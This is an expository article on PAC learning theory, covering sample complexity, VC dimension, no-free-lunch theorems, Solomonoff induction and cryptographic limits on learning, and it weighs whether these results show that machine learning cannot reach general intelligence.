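# Does PAC learning theory show that machine learning cannot reach general intelligence? The theorems, the human comparison and the evidence

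## What PAC learning is and how the argument against general intelligence runs

Probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning, is a mathematical model of learning from examples. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed it in 1984, and it became one of the foundations of computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a learner needs. In the model, a learner sees a random sample of labelled cases and picks a rule for labelling new ones. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, the rule mislabels only a small share of new cases from the same source.

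Some theorems about the model show that a simple algorithm can learn a whole family of rules from a modest sample. Others show that for certain families no algorithm can do this, or that none can do it in a reasonable time. Several writers have concluded from such limits that machine learning, which builds programs by fitting them to data, cannot produce general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform about as wide a range of tasks as people can. Whether this conclusion follows depends a good deal on details of the definitions that informal versions of the argument leave out.

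### The definition

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, wanted to do for learning what computability theory had done for mechanical calculation. He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. His learner can call two routines. EXAMPLES returns random positive instances of the concept, with frequencies "determined arbitrarily by nature", and ORACLE returns whether a case the learner chooses is an instance. A class of concepts is learnable if some algorithm will, with high probability, find a program that never accepts a non-instance and misses only a small fraction of the true instances. The algorithm must also run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

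In the version now in textbooks, there is no ORACLE, and the learner sees negative examples as well as positive ones. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates it with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to work out, from colour and softness, which papayas taste good. Each papaya is an instance, and a target rule f gives every instance its correct label, tasty or not. The examples come from a data distribution D, which specifies how likely each kind of papaya is to turn up in the market. The newcomer knows neither f nor D, but has a set of rules to choose from, called the hypothesis class H. The basic version of the model assumes that f is in H.

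The learner receives m independent random examples from D, each with its correct label, and outputs a rule h. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a new instance from D. An algorithm PAC-learns H if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size m such that, for every target rule f in H and every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm outputs a rule whose error is at most ε. The sample size m can depend on ε, δ and H, but not on D or f. The smallest m that works is called the sample complexity.

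Both tolerances are unavoidable. As *Understanding Machine Learning* points out, a random sample can always turn out to be useless, for example if it contains the same papaya over and over, so the learner must be allowed a small probability of failure, δ. Even a representative sample will miss some rare details of the source, so the learner must also be allowed some error, ε. Agnostic PAC learning, a more forgiving variant, drops the assumption that H contains a perfect rule and requires only that the learner's error be within ε of that of the best rule in H.

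### Why the guarantee covers every distribution

PAC learning requires one sample size to work for every distribution. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, justifies this seemingly strict requirement on the grounds that in general nobody knows much about the settings in which nature will require a learner to perform, so the model assumes as little about them as possible. An engineer controls the hypothesis class and can count the examples, but usually cannot write down the distribution of photographs or sentences that a program will encounter. A bound that does not depend on the distribution still applies. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, called such a guarantee extremely robust for this reason.

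Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, calls the PAC definition an extremely worst-case notion, since m must be large enough for the hardest possible source, and a person who knows something about the actual source can often manage with fewer examples. A theorem that no algorithm PAC-learns some class with m examples means that each algorithm fails on some distribution and some target. It does not determine how well an algorithm will do on any particular problem.

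In another respect the definition is lenient. D can be any distribution, but the learner is tested on the same D that supplied its examples. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest, where its learning may be of no use. Such a difference between the training cases and later ones is called distribution shift, and the basic PAC guarantee does not cover it.

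### How many examples a finite class needs

If H contains finitely many rules, a short calculation gives a number of examples that is enough. The learner outputs any rule in H that fits its whole sample, and we call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε.

A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with all m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, and this is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that even one of them survives the sample is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this no greater than δ and taking logarithms yields

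m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The bound does not depend on the distribution D because the training examples and the new cases are both drawn from D. A rule that would often be wrong on new cases will also often be wrong on the training examples, so it can be detected from the sample.

Suppose a learner classifies mushrooms by 20 yes/no features, with ε = δ = 0.05, and considers only "and" rules, such as "has a ring and does not have pores". Such a rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 possible rules, about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of this number is only about 22, and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by ε gives roughly 500 examples.

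Finding a rule that fits is easy too. Servedio describes an elimination algorithm that goes back to Valiant's paper. It starts with a rule that imposes all 40 possible conditions, which no mushroom can satisfy because every feature would have to be both present and absent. For each positive example, it removes the conditions that the example violates. The first positive example removes 20 of the 40, and later ones remove those that turn out not to matter. With 500 examples, this takes at most 20,000 checks and doesn't require searching through the 3.5 billion rules.

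Now suppose the learner considers every possible rule. There are 2^20 distinct mushrooms, or 1,048,576, and a rule may label each of them either way, so |H| = 2^(2^20). Its natural logarithm is about 727,000, and the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, nearly 14 times the number of distinct mushrooms. Part of the excess comes from slack in the calculation and part from random draws repeating earlier ones. Even if all kinds were equally common, it would take about 3.1 million draws to see 95 percent of them. On either figure, the learner succeeds only after seeing nearly every kind. For any rule that fits the sample, the class also contains one that fits just as well and gives the opposite answer on every unseen mushroom, so the learner cannot infer anything about unseen mushrooms from the examples.

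### Inductive bias

The difference between 500 and 14.5 million comes from a decision made before any data came in. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a learner that memorises its sample to show what happens without such a decision. It predicts "tasty" only for papayas it has tasted and liked, and "not tasty" for all others. It makes no mistakes on its sample, but half of the papayas in their example are tasty, so it is wrong half the time on new fruit. To prevent this, they have the learner commit in advance to a restricted class of rules, such as those that pick out a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness.

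A restriction of this kind is an inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer some rules to others, including built-in knowledge and architecture. A learner needs some bias to generalize beyond its sample, but the bias has to suit the problem. For example, a learner restricted to "and" rules will never find a good rule if mushrooms are poisonous when exactly one of two features is present.

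The finite-class formula reflects a learner's bias only through the size of H. A learner with a very large H may still strongly prefer some rules in it, such as short ones, and judging its bias by the size of H would then underestimate it.

### VC dimension

Counting the possible rules gives no bound when there are infinitely many. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of learning what "medium build" means for men, where the true rule is a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". On a chart of height against weight this is a rectangle, and there are infinitely many rectangles. A simple learner still does well by drawing the tightest rectangle around the positive examples it has seen. Blumer and colleagues prove that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough, which is about 350 when the tolerances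 ε and δ are both 0.05.

The VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the count. It measures how flexible a hypothesis class is and equals the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

An interval on a line can serve as a rule that labels the points inside it positive and all others negative. Given two points, at 3 and 7, some interval covers both, another covers only 3, another only 7, and another neither, so all four labellings are possible. With a third point at 5, one labelling is impossible, because an interval that covers 3 and 7 must also cover 5. The same is true of any three points, so intervals have VC dimension 2.

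For upright rectangles on a flat chart, the number is 4. If four points are placed like north, east, south and west on a compass, every selection of them can be enclosed by a rectangle that leaves out the rest. No arrangement of five points allows this. The smallest upright rectangle around all five has only four sides, so at least one point isn't needed to fix the position of a side, and any upright rectangle that contains the other four also contains that point.

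Blumer and colleagues prove that a class is PAC-learnable, with one sample size for all distributions and targets, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A finite class H has dimension at most log₂ |H|, so the "and" rules on 20 features have dimension at most 31. The class of all rules on those features has dimension 2^20, since it can label every possible input in every possible way. The class of all convex polygons has infinite dimension, so no single sample size works, but a learner can still learn the class if the sample may grow with the number of sides.

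Haussler used the VC dimension to measure inductive bias, with a lower dimension meaning a stronger bias. He applied this measure to the set of rules that an algorithm would output for targets of a given complexity and a sample of a given size. An algorithm that prefers rules with few conditions therefore counts as more strongly biased than one that does not, even if both can express the same rules.

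### Too many examples and too much computation

A learner can run short of examples without running short of computing time, and vice versa. Memorising mushrooms takes very little computation per mushroom but requires millions of mushrooms. The opposite case, in which there are enough examples but not enough computing time, is less familiar. The finite-class formula can be rewritten in terms of the length of a rule's description. At ε = 0.05, each bit needed to specify a rule adds about 14 to the number of examples required. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention, as a fairly mild restriction, the class of all rules that a C++ program of up to a billion bits can carry out. This class includes almost any yes/no classifier that a programmer could write in 125 megabytes. By the formula, about 14 billion labelled examples would be enough to learn any of them. That number is large, but it grows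 in proportion to the maximum program length, not exponentially.

Somebody still has to find a program that fits the 14 billion examples. Trying every program in turn would work in principle but never finish in practice. Servedio makes the same point about circuits, the networks of simple logical operations from which computers are built. A polynomial number of examples is enough for learning circuits of polynomial size, but finding one that fits the examples is often computationally hard. Valiant already suspected this. He noted that a good encryption scheme is easy to run for anyone with the key, and that its security amounts to a guarantee that nobody can learn it from examples in a feasible time.

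A class is efficiently learnable if the number of examples and the computing time needed to learn it both grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Valiant's definition included both requirements, but textbooks often treat them separately. Writers who say that something is "not learnable" do not always make clear which requirement fails.

### The argument from too much data

The argument that machine learning cannot reach general intelligence has three versions, which rely on different parts of PAC learning theory. The version about data goes as follows.

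1. A learner's rule is trustworthy on new cases only if the sample was large enough for its hypothesis class.
2. A learner with general intelligence must be able to acquire almost any rule, so its hypothesis class must be close to the class of all rules.
3. For the class of all rules, the necessary sample grows exponentially with the number of features and soon exceeds all the data there could ever be.
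4. Therefore machine learning cannot produce general intelligence from the data available.

Premise 3 is sound, since 300 yes/no features allow more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Premise 1 has two gaps. First, the formula derived above gives a number of examples that is enough, but a different theorem is needed to show that fewer would not be. Second, such theorems exist, but they concern the worst distribution, and a learner without a guarantee for every distribution may still do very well on the one it faces.

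The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which no theorem of PAC learning establishes. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) comes close to establishing it for one definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the capacity to learn any task from data. It concludes that no learning is general independently of a distribution of tasks, relying on the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no learner beats the others on average over all possible problems. That conclusion seems right and counts against the definition, but it counts much less against general intelligence in the sense of matching people's range, because the tasks people learn are a small and highly structured part of all possible tasks. A learner whose hypothesis class was "any program of moderate length" would have enormous range and would not need exponential data.

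Some objections about data rest on measurements rather than a theorem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticized the view that larger models and more data will be enough. In *Breaking news*, he cites a finding that models trained on images and text need exponentially more data for each steady gain on tasks they were not trained for, and he predicts that they will need more data than is available. His prediction extrapolates from measurements, so new measurements could overturn it, whereas they could not overturn a theorem.

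*General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a different argument to derive a limit on how general an intelligence can be. Its main theorem implies that training an agent to generalise over a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and limited data is one thing that makes such models hard to learn. But the result holds for any agent, natural or artificial, so it gives no reason to think that the limit is lower for machines.

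### The argument from too much computation

In this version the examples may be plentiful, and the difficulty lies in extracting the rule from them.

1. To behave as intelligently as a person is to compute some complicated function from situations to responses.
2. There are classes of functions that are easy to compute once known, and that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples (given standard assumptions about which problems are hard).
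3. The function behind human-like behaviour is among those that an efficient algorithm cannot learn.
4. Machine learning has only efficient algorithms to work with.
5. Therefore machine learning cannot produce general intelligence.

Learning theory supports premise 2, subject to the assumptions in the brackets, and premise 4 is hard to dispute. Premise 3 needs separate support. It does not follow from premise 2, because a few difficult functions can make a class hard to learn even when most of the functions met in practice are manageable. To establish premise 3, one would have to describe human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove something about it. Van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have a proof along these lines, but Guerzhoy (2024) disputes this claim in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*.

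### The argument from misfit

The remaining version makes no use of the bounds. It starts from what the model assumes.

1. PAC learning describes a learner that passively receives independent examples from a fixed source and faces its test on the same source.
2. Machine learning systems are learners of this kind.
3. General intelligence involves things that such a learner does not do, such as acting on the world, inventing new explanations or coping when circumstances change.
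4. Therefore machine learning, with any amount of data and computing time, will not amount to general intelligence.

*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) holds a view of this type. It argues that progress toward AGI is limited by a lack of theory rather than a lack of data. It assumes that people have general intelligence and that other instances, including artificial ones, are possible, so it objects to learning from observation, not to machines as such. Premise 2 has been open to challenge since PAC learning began, because Valiant's own learner could query an oracle.

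This version is also hard to combine with the other two. If general intelligence falls outside what PAC learning describes, the theorems about sample size and computing time do not apply to it, at least not directly. A critic who argues both that the theorems rule out general intelligence and that the theory leaves it out has to say which parts of intelligence each claim is about.

### Where these arguments stand among others

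Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke. The arguments concern whether autoregressive language models, which produce text piece by piece by predicting what comes next, can generate language at a human level. This is a narrower goal than general intelligence, but the categories apply to both with little change.

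| Category | The sceptic's claim about human-level language | Bearing of PAC theory |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer program could generate it | None: there would be no program to learn |
| Intractable | A program could, but would take far too long to run | Indirect: concerns running a program, not finding it |
| Unlearnable | A fast enough program exists, but models cannot learn it from feasible amounts of data | Direct |
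| Lacking capacity | The models cannot represent such a program | Little: concerns what H contains |
| Category error | Generating language is not a computational process at all | None |

The argument from too much data belongs under "unlearnable", and so does the argument from too much computation, although its name suggests "intractable". The intractable category concerns the computation any program would need to generate language, while the argument concerns the computation needed to find such a program. Encryption shows that these two amounts can differ greatly. Guerzhoy accordingly puts the 2024 claim under "unlearnable". However, the wording of that category mentions only data, so it combines two obstacles that learning theory separates, and more data would remedy only one of them.

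Guerzhoy classifies versions of the argument from misfit differently. Some critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, say that language models lack a model of the world. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about learnability, reasoning that sufficiently large neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the remaining question is whether they can learn a world model from text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that training on the form of language cannot in principle lead to meaning, which Guerzhoy calls a category-error argument.

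Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about learnability when spelled out. This is partly because Guerzhoy by default treats any claim of the form "the model does not contain mechanism X" as a claim about learnability, and a different default would give a different count. Reading the arguments this way is still useful in practice, because claims about what a model can learn can be tested. In 2020, Bender and Koller predicted that GPT-2, a language model of the time, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and that probably no model trained on text alone could. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums.

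## How many examples a learner needs, and why no learner suits every problem

The finite-class formula gives a number of examples that is enough, but a cleverer method might manage with far fewer. Lower bounds limit how much fewer. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, states the two classic ones. For a class of VC dimension d, with ε at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100, a PAC learner needs at least as many examples as the larger of these two numbers:

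(d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ).

In 1989, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved the bound containing d, and Blumer and colleagues proved the bound containing δ. Together, these bounds mean that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The bound containing δ comes from the chance of an unlucky sample. Suppose two rules disagree only about one kind of mushroom, which makes up a share ε of the market. If none of the m examples is of that kind, the learner can't tell which rule is right, and this happens with probability (1 − ε)^m. Keeping this probability below δ takes roughly ln(1/δ)/ε examples, even for a very simple class.

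For the mushrooms with 20 features, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the "and" rules need at least 88 examples, and the finite-class formula shows that about 530 are enough. The class of all rules has dimension 2^20, so it needs at least 655,000 examples, and each further feature roughly doubles that number. The exponential growth in the number of examples needed to learn without restrictions is therefore real, not the result of a loose calculation, which closes one of the two gaps in premise 1 of the argument from too much data. The other gap remains because the bound is for the distribution that is hardest for the algorithm.

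### The matching upper bound

For decades the best general upper bound was larger than the lower bound by a logarithmic factor, with d · ln(1/ε) in place of d. Any algorithm achieves this older bound if it outputs a rule from the class and the rule fits the sample. Hanneke removed the extra factor with an algorithm that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the sample and takes their majority vote.

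Later authors found simpler methods that do as well. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proves this for bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and has them vote. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that three classifiers are enough. The learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, finds a rule that fits each block, and takes a majority vote of the three rules. The vote is wrong only where at least two rules are wrong, and rules from independent blocks rarely make the same mistakes.

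"Optimal" here describes the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors. The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem is ten million, so for the "and" rules the theorem's bound would require several billion examples, whereas the elementary formula requires about 500. Constants aside, the best algorithm reduces the number of examples that ordinary rule-fitting needs in the worst case by at most a logarithmic factor.

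### A no-free-lunch theorem and its proof

The bound containing d rests on a result that Sutherland proves in full. For any class of VC dimension d and any learner that receives at most d/2 examples, there is a distribution, with a target in the class, on which the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof does not depend on how the learner works.

1. Choose 2m cases that the class can label in every possible way, and make them all equally likely. Such cases exist because 2m is at most d.
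2. Label each case by tossing a fair coin. Some rule in the class produces whatever labelling comes up, so the target is always in the class.
3. Give the learner m examples. It has now seen at most half of the cases, so a new case is one it has not seen with probability at least 1/2.
4. The label of an unseen case is a coin toss unrelated to anything in the sample, so the learner gets it wrong with probability 1/2. Its error, averaged over all labellings and samples, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
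5. If the average over labellings is at least 1/4, at least one labelling gives the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more. Fix that labelling as the target.
6. Let p be the probability that the learner's error on this target exceeds 1/8. Error cannot exceed 1, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

So even when a learner has seen half a million of the roughly one million kinds of mushroom, some labelling gives it at least a one-in-seven chance of being wrong about more than an eighth of the mushrooms in the market.

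The proof fixes the learner and the sample size before choosing the labelling, so a different learner that happened to favour that labelling from the start would make no mistakes. The theorem also does not provide one distribution on which a learner fails however many examples it gets. With more examples the learner may master this labelling, and the proof would then need a different one.

To cover larger samples, Sutherland makes the hard cases rare. One easy case takes up most of the probability, and the other d − 1 cases share the remaining (d − 1)/(4m). A sample of m examples then contains only about (d − 1)/4 draws of rare cases, and it has a chance of over 7 percent of missing at least half of the rare cases. When it does, the argument above applies to the rare cases alone. Multiplying the probabilities gives a chance of over 1 percent that the total error exceeds (d − 1)/(32m), which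 is the 1989 bound in another form.

### Wolpert's averaged version

Writers often confuse this theorem with David Wolpert's 1996 theorem of the same name. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Wolpert's theorem counts errors only on cases outside the sample. Averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight, every learner is right on exactly half of those cases.

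Three unseen mushrooms can be labelled in eight ways. Whatever the learner predicts, one labelling makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right, so the average is one and a half out of three. This average is the same for a learner that extends the patterns in its sample and for one that predicts the opposite.

Wolpert's theorem supports the claim that no learner is better than any other, but only if all labellings should be weighted equally. The theorem with the 1/8 and the 1/7 does not need this assumption. It supports a different claim, that every learner has some problem on which it is likely to fail, but it does not show how often such problems arise.

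### The inference to general intelligence

Researchers drew conclusions about intelligence from limits of this kind before Wolpert's theorem. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat (1992) divided a neural network's error into bias and variance. Bias is the systematic error that comes from restrictions on what the network can learn, and variance is the error that comes from the particular sample it was trained on. A network flexible enough for difficult problems in perception has low bias but high variance, and they argued that reducing the variance would take impractically large samples. They concluded that the important structure has to be built in, and that the main challenge is therefore representation rather than learning itself.

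Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) include the no-free-lunch theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of limits on AI. They suggest that a vast number of further impossibility results could be based on these theorems, but acknowledge that the theorems no longer apply once problems have more structure.

*The Relativity of AGI* applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It considers an agent's average score on a mix of tasks and proves that the lowest average any mix can give equals the agent's score on its worst task, since a mix can consist of that task alone. An agent with one serious weakness therefore cannot have a high average on every mix. The paper concludes that a claim to have built AGI is undefined, rather than false, until somebody specifies the mix.

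The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's generality, but its proof supports only a weaker claim. The proof shifts weight onto a task the agent fails, and the shift has to exceed the failure rate that the definition already tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks, the shift has to be more than 5 percent.

At its strongest, the inference from these results to general intelligence runs as follows.

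1. To do better than chance on unseen cases, a learner needs an inductive bias that suits the source.
2. Any inductive bias that suits some sources is misleading for others.
3. A system with general intelligence must handle an open-ended range of tasks, including many that its designers did not foresee.
4. So no fixed inductive bias is enough, and somebody has to supply a suitable one for each new kind of task.
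5. Therefore machine learning by itself produces specialised systems and not general intelligence.

The theorems support premises 1 and 2, and premise 3 is reasonable, but step 4 does not follow. Open-ended, unforeseen tasks can still have much in common, and one inductive bias may then suit nearly all of them. Step 4 would follow if the tasks were as varied as the set of all possible labellings, or were picked by an opponent who knew the learner. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026) gives a similar answer to those who cite the theorems against AGI.

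The result about worst tasks also does not rule out a machine matching people's range, because people have worst tasks too. *The Relativity of AGI* accepts that people are not general in its formal sense.

### What real problems have in common

The reply depends on the empirical fact that real problems share some structure a learner can exploit. Learning theory does not establish this fact. Sutherland points out that the VC dimension measures how varied a class is, but not whether its rules are simple in any objective sense. If we choose an arbitrary half of all possible mushrooms and reverse every "and" rule's answer on that half, the new class has the same VC dimension and the same guarantee, but nobody would expect it to be useful for classifying real mushrooms.

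Goldblum and colleagues look for the shared structure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A table of labels for all 1,048,576 mushrooms takes up one bit per mushroom. Counting the possible short programs shows that fewer than one such table in 10^29 can be compressed by even 100 bits. An average over all labellings is therefore an average over tables with practically no pattern. Some real knowledge has no pattern either. The last digits of a stranger's telephone number don't follow from other people's numbers, so any learner has to be told them.

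Most of the datasets Goldblum and colleagues examined are very different from randomly labelled data. They trained neural networks on tables and on collections of labelled images, then used each network to compress the labels. The better a network predicts the labels, the fewer bits it takes to record them given its predictions. Even after adding the bits needed to store the network and the decompression program, the total was usually well below the size of the raw labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

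Compressible datasets could still each need a different inductive bias. To test this, researchers took image-recognition networks, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, and trained them on tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. Each column of the table became a pixel, so the assumption about neighbours was useless. The networks still did well on new cases. A bound based on how far the trained network can be compressed accounted for most of their performance, which suggests that they did well because of a general preference for simple rules.

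The language model GPT-3 had a similar preference. When it was tested on number sequences generated from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, the probability it gave a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became more complex. Untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also favoured simple, repetitive sequences, so at least part of the preference comes from the design of the network rather than from training on human text.

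Step 4 also assumes that somebody must choose a learner for each task. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could make the choice by trying 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out examples. With probability above 99 percent, the chosen model's error on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-out ones. In the finite-class formula, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so searching a long list takes little extra data. However, a suitable model must be on the list, and trying 100 million models would take a lot of computing.

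The field has also largely replaced separate systems for vision, language and tabular data with transformers, the network design behind current language models. This counts against Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat's prediction that hard perceptual problems would need extensive built-in structure, although the image-recognition networks that came before transformers did have the kind of structure they recommended.

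Published datasets probably overstate how orderly the world is, because people usually assemble a dataset when they expect to find a pattern in it. Classifying rows of a table is also a small part of what people do. Goldblum and colleagues show that one inductive bias can suit many unrelated problems, which is enough to block step 4, but they do not show that it suits everything a person can learn.

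### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that favors simplicity and is, at least in theory, fully general. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe it as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with Occam's preference for the simplest.

The method treats learning as predicting the next bit of a sequence. It gives every program that could be producing the sequence a weight that halves with each extra bit of the program's length. It then discards the programs whose output contradicts the bits seen so far and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among the rest.

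Solomonoff later proved a limit on the errors of this method, which *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states as a formula. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 and the true probability, and square it. If a computable source μ produces the sequence, the expected sum of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is at most

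K(μ) · (ln 2)/2,

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the limit is about 347. The prediction can then be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 steps on average, however long the sequence continues. As *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes, it follows that the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

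This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, although Rathmanner and Hutter observe that it appears to. A calculation for the mushroom table shows why. If the labels are random, the shortest description of the table is about as long as the table itself, and the formula allows a total error of about 363,000. Predicting 50 percent every time would give a total of only 262,144, because each step would contribute a quarter. So Solomonoff's guarantee is worthless on random labels, as Wolpert's theorem requires, though it is very strong on sources with short descriptions.

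Solomonoff induction shows that a learner can have an inductive bias and still be general, in the sense that it eventually learns any source a computer could simulate. But no computer can carry it out, because computing its weights exactly would require knowing what every program will eventually output, and no algorithm can determine that.

### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable method has the same range. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is then wrong at every step of the resulting sequence. The program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

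Legg says a predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much data and computing time that takes. Some predictors can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. By the argument just given, each must have a complexity of about n or more, because otherwise the sequence that defeats it would be one of those it is supposed to learn. Legg also proves that, once n is large enough, no particular program can be proved within a given formal system to have this ability. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, and concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

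These results count against a short master algorithm that would learn everything from scratch, but much less against a large trained model, which is not a short program. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the latest models have about a trillion parameters, whose values depend directly on the training data. A model can acquire from its data the complexity that Legg's theorem requires, without a programmer writing it in.

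Legg also proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose first n symbols some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. Only sequences that take longer than this to generate can require a complex predictor, and it is hard to see how a physical process, or a person, could produce one. The short predictor is general enough to learn all the others, but it needs too much computing time to be of practical use. To predict the symbol after the hundredth, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for about 10^30 steps each.

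### Universal prediction in a feasible time

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, ask whether something like Solomonoff's method could run in a reasonable time if the source's running time is also limited. They suppose that an unknown program of s bits, which may use random numbers, generates the observations in at most t steps. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in t and predicts the next observation accurately at almost every position. In one version, it needs a number of observations proportional to s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor when the required confidence is fixed. A learner therefore needs few observations if the source has a short description, even though it is not given that description.

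The algorithm works only if it is easy to estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. There is good reason to doubt that it is, because encryption relies on pseudorandom generators, which are short, fast programs whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random strings. An efficient way to estimate program length would make that distinction possible.

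Fortnow proves that if a model of limited computing power learns from such a generator and fits its output at least as well as a uniform distribution does, the model must itself be almost uniform. It therefore represents a pattern that it cannot find as pure chance.

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a result without any unproven assumption. They construct a family of efficient algorithms that can predict the next bit, to any fixed accuracy, for every source on which some efficient algorithm can do so. The algorithms don't need an inductive bias chosen for each source, although one setting, which governs the running time, must be large enough. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because the guarantee covers only long enough sequences from sources that some efficient algorithm can predict. The method fails on sources that no efficient algorithm can predict, and Hirahara and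 Nanashima warn that it may be too slow to use in practice.

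## Functions too costly to learn, and what teaching the steps changes

Cryptographers have spent decades designing sources that no efficient algorithm can predict. Learning theorists have used their ciphers to show, under standard assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can learn some simple classes, even though a modest number of examples would be enough to learn them if computing time were unlimited.

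### Decryption as a learning problem

Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) turned Valiant's earlier remark about encryption into a theorem. It starts from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt made-up messages and collect any number of encrypted messages paired with their originals. These pairs are labelled examples of decryption, so if an efficient learner could learn to decrypt from them, the system would be insecure.

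In the RSA system, the owner picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product N and another number e. To encrypt a number x, the sender computes x^e and keeps only the remainder after division by N. The owner can use p and q to work out a number d that reverses the encryption. Raising the encrypted number to the power d, and again keeping the remainder, gives back x. Nobody has published a polynomial-time method for recovering x on an ordinary computer without p and q.

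With p = 3, q = 11 and e = 3, N is 33 and d is 7. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. The owner recovers 4 by computing 31⁷ and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. Kearns and Valiant turn this into a yes/no learning problem as follows.

1. Each case contains N, e and an encrypted number, together with that number's square, fourth power, eighth power and so on, all as remainders.
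2. The label records whether the original x was odd.
3. For anyone who knows d, the labelling rule is simple. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, it multiplies the first three powers on the list, 31, 4 and 16. The product leaves remainder 4, so x was even.
4. Anyone can produce examples without knowing d, by choosing x, encrypting it and noting whether it is odd.
5. Suppose an efficient learner, given such examples, could predict the labels of new cases slightly better than chance. A 1988 theorem by Alexi and colleagues shows how to recover the whole of x from a slight advantage in guessing its last binary digit, so the learner would break RSA.

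"Slightly" means being right with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n), where n is the length of a case and p(n) is any polynomial, so the advantage may shrink as the cases get longer. Because each case lists the powers, most of the decryption is already done, and a very shallow circuit can do the rest. The result therefore covers several modest classes: logical formulas of polynomial size, threshold circuits of constant depth (a simplified kind of neural network), and finite automata that accept only strings of one length. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had shown in 1986 that general circuits, which are far more powerful than any of these classes, are not efficiently learnable if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute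 and hard to invert.

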